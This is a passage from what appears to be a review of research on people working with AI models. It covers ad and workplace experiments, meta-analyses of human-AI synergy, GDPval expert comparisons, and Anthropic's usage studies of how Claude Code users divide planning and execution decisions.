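Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X in early 2025. The ads received 4.9 million views and 7,546 clicks. Those made with the agent and those made by human pairs did about equally well on clicks, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. The click rate for ads made with the agent was probably between 6% lower and 4% higher than for ads made by human pairs.

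Ads with better-rated text got more clicks, about 3.5% more for each point on the scale. Ads made with the agent had better text, and Ju and Aral estimate that this raised clicks by about 1%, a gain they argue the overall comparison hid. Their estimate assumes that better text caused the extra clicks. The gain is very small. With a click rate of about 0.15%, it amounts to one or two extra clicks per 100,000 views.

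The field test is still valuable because it compares raters' opinions with what readers did, which neither the P&G experiment nor the consultants' shoe task could do. A difference of a third of a point on the raters' scale corresponded to almost no difference in clicks, although ads for an annual report get few clicks however good they are. Gains in rated quality elsewhere may also shrink when customers respond to the finished work.

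### More similar ideas

Work done with a model was also more uniform. Ju and Aral used software that represents each ad's text as a point, with similar texts close together, and measured each ad's distance from its group's average. Ads made with the agent were about 0.09 closer to their group's average, against a baseline distance of about 0.30. People who delegated more wrote more typical ads. The measure covers only the text, so the images may have varied just as much. The P&G researchers also found that proposals written with the model were more alike, as in the Liebherr experiment.

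At P&G, the quality of ideas varied as much when people used the model as when they didn't, and the researchers took this as evidence against a loss of variety. But ideas can vary in quality and still be about the same few things. Suppose that 50 employees each propose an idea, and that the quality scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The best idea will score about 82 on average. Now suppose that a model raises the mean by P&G's 0.37 standard deviations, to about 64, but that many employees propose nearly the same thing, leaving only ten really different ideas. The best of those will score about 79 on average. In this example, the model raises the best score only if at least 20 or so of the 50 ideas are really different.

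Neither experiment measured how many different ideas people produced, so nobody knows which side of that line a real company would be on. A company that needs one competent proposal has little reason to worry about variety, but a company that collects ideas from many people could ask them to write down their own before using the model, which is close to what Ju and Aral recommend.

### A set procedure or a change of attitude

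People in the P&G and advertising experiments largely decided for themselves how to use the model. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tested whether people do better when told how to use it. They studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., in 194 pairs. Everyone had Copilot, an AI assistant for office work sold by Microsoft, where all the researchers worked.

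Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs could work however they liked, while the rest had to discuss the plan on a video call and then have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript. Later in the session, everyone had training and then wrote a second document alone. People who had followed the procedure learned to treat AI as a "thought partner" by giving it context and going back and forth with it, while the others had ordinary training in Copilot's features.

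Pairs who had to follow the procedure scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, compared with 15.6 for pairs who worked as they liked, and 27% of them handed in nothing, compared with 4%. Of the 62 pairs whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 23 never managed to meet, so they couldn't follow the steps. But even the pairs who followed the procedure as intended did worse than those who worked freely. Farach and colleagues suggest that the meeting and discussion took time away from the content, and that Copilot, working from a transcript, had too little information about the company to write a specific plan.

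The gap probably overstates the harm. GPT-4o-mini graded the plans and tended to prefer longer ones, and pairs who worked freely wrote 740 words on average, compared with 454 for pairs given the procedure. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. The researchers also gave the procedure to everyone in the afternoon session and to nobody in the morning. Tiredness could explain the whole gap only if it were about three times as harmful as previous research suggests, but technical problems in the afternoon could also have contributed. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the procedure failed at this company on that day, but pairs with reliable video calls and some practice might do better with it.

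The evidence for the training is much weaker. People trained to treat AI as a thinking partner scored 18.1 out of 20 and the others 17.3, a difference that could easily be chance. More of the trained group got a perfect score (77% compared with 62%), but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing that most documents had the maximum score. More than half of the trained group handed in no second document, compared with 37% of the others, so those who did may have been more motivated. The experiment also can't show whether a procedure or training works better, because the same people had both, on different tasks.

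### Research ideas and feedback

In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) asked 35 student teams, some working with an AI and others all human, to write one-page research proposals and revise them a week later. Human reviewers scored both groups' proposals about equally, and both groups improved their proposals with revision. The comparison is rough because both kinds of team worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases.

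A second finding from this study is firmer because it compares different graders of the same proposals. GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to the proposals written with AI, but human reviewers did not. Similarly, Ju and Aral found that GPT-4o-mini rated the ads made with GPT-4o as more likely to get clicks, but human raters and real viewers did not prefer them. A company that uses a model to grade work done with a model may therefore overestimate the benefit.

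*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model as a critic of finished drafts. The experiment covered 31,020 papers that had been posted online in the first half of 2024 and not yet revised. For a random half, the researchers emailed the papers' authors a link to comments from the model, including a review, alternative titles and grammar corrections. Authors in the other group received nothing. Over the next month, the emailed group posted about 44 revised versions per 1,000 papers, compared with 39 in the other group, a relative increase of 12.55%.

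That is fewer than 80 extra revisions across more than 15,000 papers. Many authors may never have opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments could be larger. The other group received no email, so some authors may have revised only because they were reminded of their paper. The gains appeared mainly among authors who were early in their careers, had few citations or worked outside English-speaking countries. Wang and colleagues suggest that such authors have less access to criticism from colleagues. Authors who received the comments also used language models slightly more in their later papers.

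The experiment offers limited evidence on how people and models share work. The model criticised the papers and their authors decided how to respond, so the planning decisions stayed with the authors. Wang and colleagues counted revisions but did not measure whether the papers improved. An analysis of the edits found little difference in grammar and formatting, and a slight, uncertain tendency towards more substantive changes. Wang and colleagues also warn that if many scientists get comments from similar models, their papers may become more alike.

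### Longer projects and newer models

These experiments lasted from half an hour to a day, except for the students' week of revision. The pairs at P&G were mostly strangers working by video. Colleagues who have worked together for years know things about each other and the company that nobody has written down, so a model might replace less of what they contribute. But long projects also need more meetings and negotiation, which a person working with an agent can partly avoid.

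Longer projects also raise the question of whether team members should share a model. *AI and jobs* describes a 2024 experiment in which teams whose members each had their own AI did no better than teams sharing one. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), a research group's account of its own project, reports that private sessions with AI left members without a shared understanding of the work, and that the AI produced material faster than the group could evaluate it. A one-day experiment in which each pair hands in one document is unlikely to reveal either problem.

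GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judged images poorly, but a current agent would probably not have this weakness and would need fewer instructions. One person with a newer model is therefore likely to match two people without one on similar short tasks, and may well do better. The loss of variety may persist, though, because people who use the same few models will tend to get similar suggestions, however good those are. It is harder to predict whether a second person will still help produce the best ideas. None of the main experiments on pairs tested the model alone, so they can't show whether people working with a model do better than the model would by itself.

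## Experiments that also test the model working alone

The researchers in the team experiments could have tested the model alone as a third condition with little extra effort, because a model can do such work in minutes. Researchers presumably leave this condition out because they want to know whether a tool helps its users, and they don't need it to find that out. The two largest reviews of experiments that include it both found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

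### The evidence up to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review covers 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 effect sizes, each expressed as Hedges' g. Most of the AI systems were older programs that sort cases into categories, such as genuine and fake hotel reviews, and few were language models, so the review is now mainly of historical interest.

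On average, pairs outperformed people working alone by 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) but fell 0.23 short of the better partner working alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI did better alone. Where the person did better, the pair beat the person by 0.46. Where the AI did better, the pair beat the person by 0.74 but fell 0.54 short of the AI, as with the analyst whose edited brief scored worse than the model's own draft.

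The kind of task mattered too. On decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, pairs did 0.27 worse than the better partner. On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did 0.19 better, but that gain comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in, which an AI can do while the person supplies the idea.

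In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and the person made the final choice. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. Their average effect was positive (0.22) but very uncertain, so the review provides very little evidence about people who divide the work with an AI.

### A review that updates itself

A review of this kind takes so long to produce that the tools it covers have usually changed by the time it appears. For their October 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents do most of the work and repeat the process on a schedule. The researchers first searched two databases in June 2026 and added the studies from twelve earlier reviews, for a total of 1,759 records. For each paper that qualifies, an agent collects every paper it cites and every paper that cites it. The next round starts from the newly accepted papers. By 26 October,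 the collection had grown to 15,495 records.

GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, screened titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. GPT-6 Astra then read the full texts, accepted 420 and extracted the average score, the standard deviation and the number of participants for each condition. A paper qualified only if it was in English, had passed peer review and measured how well people performed a task with and without generative AI.

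Agents can misread papers, so the researchers had a model from another company, Claude Fable 5.1, recheck 30 random papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after a full reading, and it found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. Finding no errors in 30 papers is encouraging but still compatible with errors in up to about one paper in ten. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, as what they call a sanity check. Neither audit is large enough to show how many suitable papers the agents excluded.

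| | 2024 review | October 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly older, non-generative systems | Generative models only |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes that include the AI alone | 370 | 171 |

The two reviews share almost no studies, yet they show the same pattern. The size of the loss in the newer review is much less certain than its direction. For both averages, about 93% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The synergy estimate also comes from only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for augmentation. Removing eight experiments with unusual results shrank the loss from 0.35 to 0.20, though it remained statistically significant.

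Picking the better partner after seeing the scores also makes pairs look slightly worse than they are. If a person and a model are equally good, one will still score higher by luck in any given experiment, and the review compares the pair with that higher score. This probably matters little where one partner is much better, but it could explain part of the pairs' loss where the two are close.

Publication bias is a bigger concern for the average gain over people alone (0.53). Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A second test found no missing studies, so the evidence is mixed, but 0.53 may well be too high. The link between smaller experiments and larger effects was weaker for synergy (p = 0.098).

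### Which tasks and arrangements did better

In comparisons between experiments, people gained more from a model that was better than they were. Models outperformed people by a wider margin on decision tasks than on creation tasks. Crowdworkers, who do small jobs online for pay, gained less than other participants.

When the person was stronger than the model, pairs did not beat the person alone by a wide margin. This weakens one of the more hopeful findings from 2024, a clear gain of 0.46 for such pairs in older experiments. That gain counted as synergy because the pair did better than its stronger member. With generative models, it is less clear that a strong person will improve by working with a weaker model.

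Experiments that divided the work between the person and the model showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.005) and better results on synergy (p = 0.031). This is consistent with the hint from the three experiments in the 2024 review. But researchers may divide the work mainly on tasks that are easy to divide, so the tasks could explain the difference. The review also tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.031 is weak evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these comparisons as ideas for new experiments.

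Requiring peer review keeps out poor studies but also delays the evidence. A trial that tests one generation of models may not appear in a journal until one or two generations later, so even a review dated October 2026 mostly describes older models.

### Gains on questions the model could not answer

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reached a more favourable result with a different method. They reanalysed an experiment in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine more with a chatbot. Participants were randomly assigned a chatbot running on either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They earned ten cents for each correct answer.

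People working alone were right 55.5% of the time, Llama 39% and GPT-4o 71%. Working with Llama raised people's accuracy by 16 percentage points, and working with GPT-4o raised it by 24. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but a gain over the person alone shows only augmentation. The pairs also passed the stricter test of doing better than either partner alone. People with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone by perhaps eight percentage points, going by these averages.

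People could have gained partly by copying the model's right answers, so the researchers looked at questions the model could not solve alone. Having the model still multiplied people's odds of a right answer on those questions by about 2.2, enough to raise a 50% chance to 69%. On questions that both partners would probably have got wrong alone, pairs scored 4.6 points higher (interval 0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by always taking the more accurate partner's answer. A chatbot that gives the wrong final answer may still supply a useful formula or definition, and a person may notice where its reasoning goes wrong. The data can't show which of these happened most often.

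The method also separates two skills. For each person and question, Riedl and Weidmann estimate

Pr(right alone) = f(θ − β)

Pr(right with the model) = f(κ − β − γ)

Here θ is the person's skill when working alone, κ is their skill when working with a model, β is how hard the question is, and γ is how much the difficulty changes when a model is available. The function f turns any number into a probability. If working with a model took no separate skill, κ would follow θ.

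Skill alone and skill with a model were only moderately correlated, at 0.34. With that correlation, about 61% of people in the top half when working alone would also be in the top half with a model, compared with 50% if the two skills were unrelated. However, three questions are a poor measure of skill, and among people who answered six questions alone, the correlation rose to 0.64. Even then, at least 38% of the variation in skill with a model was unrelated to skill alone.

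In these data, the model narrowed the gap between people who were strong and weak alone, partly because the strong ones had less room to improve. People who were good at working with the model also gained more. This may help to explain why the trials on consultants, students and shopkeepers disagreed about who gains most, since a trial would find the first effect if it measured only solo skill and the second if it measured skill with the tool.

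The people who did better with the model tended to write messages that took account of what information it had and lacked. The same people were no better at answering questions alone. Language models scored the messages on this, and a clearly written question might score high even if its writer hadn't considered what information the model had, so Riedl and Weidmann do not claim to have shown a cause.

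Their results conflict with the average loss in the two larger reviews. Riedl and Weidmann think conversation explains the difference. They applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer with an explanation but could not reply. Those people gained only on questions the AI got right. But conversation can't be the whole explanation, because the 2026 review covers only generative models and still found an average loss.

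The relative ability of the person and the model may matter as much. Llama was weaker than the average participant, and GPT-4o was better by only about 15 points. A current model would answer nearly all of these questions correctly, so a person working with it could rarely improve its answers and could make them worse.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

The older experiment with one-way advice shows over-reliance. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who didn't. Riedl and Weidmann also calculated how much people would gain if they always chose the right answer when either they or the AI had it. Participants achieved only 21–38% of that gain, partly because they followed the AI's mistakes and partly because they overruled it when it was right.

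*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), reports both kinds of mistake in medicine. In a 2023 study, radiologists reading mammograms were right about 80% of the time. When a supposed AI suggested the wrong reading, their accuracy fell to between 20% and 45%. The drop was smaller for more experienced radiologists, but their accuracy still fell.

Physicians in a 2024 trial made the opposite mistake and hardly used what GPT-4 offered. Those working without it had a median score of 74% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with it scored 76%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself, so it could have raised the scores of the physicians who had it by about 16 points. They may have rejected its suggestions or never asked for them in a useful way, and the scores don't show which.

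A trial that only compared physicians with and without GPT-4 would have found no effect. That finding would be accurate, but it could lead a hospital to conclude that GPT-4 was bad at diagnosis.

As an AI gets more accurate, wrongly overruling it should come to do more harm than wrongly following it. Riedl and Weidmann's estimates fit this. People switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 12.3% of questions with Llama and 8.6% with GPT-4o. In most of those GPT-4o cases, the model's advice had been correct.

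A better model may also make people less careful. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which recruiters given a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and made worse choices than those given a deliberately flawed one. This loss of care can offset some of the gain from a better model.

### Learning when to trust the model

People can learn to judge a source of advice if they find out whether the advice was right, but most participants in these experiments never found out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 review and recorded what chances participants had to learn. The typical study was one session of 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition, and only three of those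 looked at whether people used the AI differently as they went along.

Pairs did slightly better than the better partner alone in studies with feedback (0.12) and slightly worse in studies without it (−0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The estimated difference between the two kinds of study was 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69.

Feedback seemed to matter more when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, pairs beat the better partner by 0.30, and with explanations alone they fell short of it by 0.31. This would account for the 2024 review's finding that explanations made no difference on average. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and a person who never learns which answers were wrong has no reason to become more sceptical.

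The evidence for this is thin because only 24 effect sizes came from studies with both feedback and explanations, and no study randomly varied whether people got feedback. Studies with feedback may also differ in other ways, such as using tasks that people can learn. Berger and colleagues accept that only new experiments could settle the question. They also note that most studies report an average over the whole session, which hides any improvement towards the end and may make feedback look less useful than it is.

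If they are right, the reviews understate what people experienced in working with a model could achieve with it, especially in work that gives quick and reliable feedback. A programmer can run tests and see within minutes whether a model's code works. But a consultant who recommends the wrong brand may not find out for years, if ever, so even long experience with a model might not teach her when to overrule it.

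### Experts and models on professional work

OpenAI's GDPval is closer to a client's brief than multiple-choice questions or hotel reviews are, because professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its tasks on their own work. Patwardhan and colleagues had people grade the results on 220 of the 1,320 tasks. For each task, experts from the same occupation read the instructions and ranked unlabelled pieces of work, one by a human expert and the others by models. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The grading was not perfectly blind, since some models have a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

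The best model in the 2025 study was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the expert's on 47.6% of tasks. Models did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and worse as tasks got longer.

GDPval tested the expert alone and the model alone but not the two together, so its speeds for an expert who reviews the model's drafts are calculated rather than measured. These speeds are lower for models before GPT-5. The calculation for repeated attempts assumes that the expert keeps requesting and reviewing new drafts until one is good enough.

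| Model | Drafts that graders preferred to the expert's | Expert's speed with one attempt | Expert's speed with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

With GPT-4o, the expert would have lost time, and persisting with it would have more than doubled the job's length. Drafting with GPT-5 and reviewing the result takes about 113 minutes, and a usable draft saves 404 minutes, so a model has to produce a usable draft more than about 28% of the time (113 ÷ 404) for an expert to save time by trying it.

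This calculation assumes that the expert keeps the model's draft whenever it is better than her own work and rejects it whenever it is worse, so the pair could never do worse than either partner. People in the one-way advice experiment captured at most 38% of the gain from such perfect judgement. GDPval's graders often disagreed, so a single reviewer would also make some wrong choices. The estimate therefore overstates the expert's judgement, though it understates her speed.

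### Current scores and the cost of review

Scores have risen a great deal since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the expert on 84.9% of tasks, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stronger models OpenAI has released since do not necessarily do better on this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, and in September it rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap of that size means that Astra's work would win about 44% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 steps per task where GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, so it may have done less work on each one.

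If drafting and reviewing take as long with GPT-5.5 as with GPT-5, and an expert can use any draft that is at least as good as her own work, a task would take her about 175 minutes on average instead of 404. She would be 2.3 times as fast and would spend most of that time reviewing.

The value of that review depends on how bad the rejected drafts are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to a human's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". In about 29% of the ratings, the expert judged the draft unfit for use, including 3% that judged it harmful or dangerously wrong. In 23%, the expert thought the model's draft was better than the human's.

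If GPT-5.5's losing drafts were as bad as GPT-5's, four or five of every 100 drafts would be unfit for use. Reviewing all 100 would take about 180 hours, or roughly 40 hours for each unfit draft. That much time might be worth spending to catch a wrong diagnosis in a hospital, but not to catch a poor slide deck. The estimate leaves out the improvements a reviewer would make to some usable drafts, and she would miss some of the unfit ones.

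OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that larger gains on GDPval were associated with faster growth in business use of its most capable models. This is a modest sign that the scores measure something customers value, though companies also adopt new models for many other reasons.

GDPval probably overstates how well a model works alone, because an experienced professional wrote each task's instructions and gathered the files, and so had already decided what to produce and from which material. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval's "model alone" is therefore closer to a model working for an expert who has already made the planning decisions. An analyst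 whose client asks only for "something on these three companies" would still have to make those decisions or find out whether the model can.

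## Usage records: who plans, who executes and who checks

Records of real sessions with agents show who makes the planning decisions that come up during work outside tests like GDPval. They cover far more people and tasks than any experiment, but they have no comparison group.

### Counting decisions

The largest such study is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 sessions in which roughly 235,000 people used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and other computer work, between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had a language model analyse the transcripts.

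For each session, the model lists the meaningful decisions and sorts them into two kinds. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. The model then assigns each decision to the person or to Claude, which gives the person's share of each kind for every session. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

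In a typical session, the person wrote about four prompts. Claude took an average of around ten actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than 100. It took about eight actions per prompt when people made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

These shares don't show that people plan better than Claude would. The tool's design may encourage the split. Claude Code has a plan mode, which separates exploring a problem from acting on it, and Anthropic's *Best practices* advises users to explore and plan before coding. The study also leaves out sessions in which nobody interacts with the agent, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so across all use of Claude Code people probably make a smaller share of the decisions than the study reports.

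### One session from start to finish

Suppose the analyst wants to compare the debts of three companies and gives an agent a folder with three years of their annual reports. Her first prompt sets the question, the period and a rule that only the annual reports count as sources. The agent opens the nine files and proposes a plan. It will divide each company's debt by its yearly operating profit, convert everything to dollars at year-end exchange rates and ignore one-off costs.

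She accepts the plan but asks the agent to exclude a division that one company has sold, and to make sure its totals match those printed in the reports before it finishes. She also asks for a spreadsheet with the original figures on a separate sheet and the ratios rounded to one decimal place. The agent writes a short program to extract the figures and runs it. One company's totals come out a thousand times too large because its report gives figures in thousands and the others use millions. The agent corrects the units and runs the program again, and the totals match.

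The same company's debt now looks too low to her. She remembers that the company lists its long-term leases in a separate note and tells the agent to include them. The agent finds the note and recalculates. Finally, she asks for a summary that opens with the company whose debt is growing fastest, and the agent writes it.

| | The analyst | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planning decisions | 7: the question, the period, the sources, excluding the division, matching the printed totals, including the leases, how the summary opens | 3: the measure of debt, the exchange rates, ignoring one-off costs |
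| Execution decisions | 3: the spreadsheet, the separate sheet, the rounding | 12: among them the order of reading, the design of the program, the repair of the units and the wording of the summary |

This invented session matches Anthropic's averages, but the percentages depend on how the model classifies the decisions. If it treated the analyst's three choices about the spreadsheet as planning, she would have made 10 of 13 planning decisions (77%) and no execution decisions.

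Every decision also counts equally in the percentages. Including the leases could change which company looks safest, but that decision counts the same as choosing a file name. Someone who knew nothing about leases might have accepted the first table because its totals matched the reports, and the transcript would have looked like a success.

### A working grasp of the subject

The model also rated how much each person seemed to know about the task, on five levels from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely people gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating applies to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a Python script for reconciling accounts must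 enforce counts as an expert.

A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of that gap comes from other differences between the sessions. When Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that is 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output, down from 2.4 and 5.3 times before the adjustment.

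Anthropic measured success in two main ways. The looser measure required the model to judge from the transcript that the person had at least partly achieved the goal. Verified success required full success and at least one concrete sign of it, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
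| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so deep mastery seems to add only a little to a working grasp of the subject. In sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%.

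Expertise and verified success are linked partly because of how they are measured. People who ask Claude to run tests look more expert, and passing tests also makes a judged success count as verified. Novices also trail by about 15 points on the looser measure, which doesn't require tests. But that gap could be partly circular too, because a person whose session goes badly may seem less knowledgeable in the transcript.

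Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and from the same broad group of occupations, which rules out the simplest alternative explanations for experts' better results. Expertise was not assigned at random, though, and experts may choose problems that they know an agent can solve. The analyst's correction about the leases shows how knowing the subject could cause the better results, but this is unproven. Researchers could test it by giving a random half of users a short briefing on the subject before they start.

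Occupation made less difference. Among sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. On the looser measure, the figures were 89% and 88%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers scored slightly above it. Managers may be good at directing an agent, or they may just be more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they wanted.

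These figures look more encouraging than the results of the BCG trial, where consultants with ChatGPT fell well short of data scientists on prediction problems, but those consultants had to solve the data scientists' problems, while Claude Code's users set their own goals. A lawyer's script that flags missing clauses in contracts and an engineer's repair of a payment system both count as successes if they do what the lawyer and the engineer wanted. The study therefore shows that people outside software can often get the code they ask for, but not that they could do a software engineer's job. The model also inferred each person's occupation from the transcript, which was possible for about 70% of sessions.

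### How professional developers keep control

Logs provide little evidence of why people do the planning themselves. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each between August and October 2025, and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience. To "vibe", in the paper's title, is to trust an agent's code without carefully reviewing it.

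Eleven of the 13 were designing something new, and the other two were only fixing bugs. All 11 controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one asked the agent to polish a plan that people had written.

The developers also gave the agent only a few steps at a time. The median across the group was 1.8 steps per prompt, and two developers with plans of about 70 steps never let the agent carry out more than six at once. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of ten actions per prompt, because a step here is one instruction, which may take an agent several actions to carry out.

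The developers read the agent's code less closely in fields they knew less well, where they were also less able to spot mistakes. Nine developers working within their expertise reviewed every change the agent made. Three working in unfamiliar fields let the agent lead and did not always read its code, though they watched what the program did and refused some of the extra software the agent tried to install. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the project to him.

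The survey suggests why they kept control of the design. Respondents found agents suitable for simple tasks (33 to 1) and for following a well-defined plan (28 to 2), but unsuitable for work that needs knowledge of the business or field (15 to 2). They disagreed about high-level planning: 13 considered agents suitable for it and 23 unsuitable. Twelve wrote that agents could not replace human expertise or decisions, and nobody wrote that they could.

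Huang and colleagues recruited their survey respondents through AI projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and 6% of those they emailed responded. The 13 developers knew researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The developers used models from 2025, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Huang and colleagues accept that better tools may reduce the need to read every line, but expect that production software will still need human supervision.

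Scientists seem more willing to involve a model in planning. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. When exploring possible directions, the scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. A scientist who is still exploring can easily ignore a bad suggestion, whereas a bad design for a program may take weeks to undo.

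Researchers use agents most heavily for execution. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time.

### Automation and augmentation

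Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. The index classifies conversations as automation or augmentation. In automation, the person hands over a whole task, such as translating a document, or asks only for adjustments, such as a more casual tone. In augmentation, the person works through the task with Claude, has Claude check something or uses it to learn.

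In the index, augmentation is a style of conversation. This differs from human augmentation, because the index does not measure what people would have produced alone. Someone might discuss a report with Claude for an hour and end up with a worse one than they would have written without it.

On Claude.ai, the chat website, the split between augmentation and automation has stayed close to even. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives an augmentation share of 57% in January 2025 and 52% in the January 2026 edition of the study. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives 53% for February 2026. Automation is more common among businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Anthropic classed 77% of those uses as automation in the September 2025 edition.

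The split between automation and augmentation in chat can stay steady while people delegate more work overall, because coding work has been moving out of chat. For example, if 100 chat conversations are split evenly between the two, and ten of each move to an agent that does the whole task, chat still shows an even split, but only 40% of the work across both tools now counts as augmentation. Data from the business connection don't show how large this shift is. Automation there fell sharply by February 2026, but a growing share of that traffic comes from Claude Code, which splits each job into many small calls that the classifier labels separately.

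The June 2026 edition gives more direct evidence that the tool changes how much people delegate. Anthropic had a model rate how much Claude decided by itself in each session, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Sessions in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than those in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same kind of output, and the rest because they used the tools for different things. For a blog post, the median chat or Cowork user went through 13 rounds with Claude, while the median Claude Code user wrote one prompt. Claude Code users choose stronger models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used Claude Sonnet.

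However, people don't delegate most on the best-paid work. Users took 1.53 times as many turns in conversations about tasks from higher-wage occupations as in conversations about tasks from lower-wage ones, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier also went back and forth with Claude more than newer users and gave it fewer one-off orders. Their conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed, or three points when comparing the same narrow tasks. They may have learned to use the model better, but people who got poor results may also have left before the six months were up, leaving those whom Claude suited from the start.

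Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent running and configuring software rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on data analysis and writing combined rose from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic also had a model estimate what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose by 27%.

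Anthropic released stronger models during those months, which probably left fewer bugs to fix. But new users also joined, and people averaged fewer than two sessions each, so it's unclear from the data whether the same people changed how they worked. The price estimates are rough, and Anthropic uses them only to compare tasks with each other over time.

All these figures describe one company's customers, who are unlike the workforce as a whole. Of about 9,700 users surveyed for the June edition, roughly 30% worked in computing, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

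### Checking, and what happens to the work

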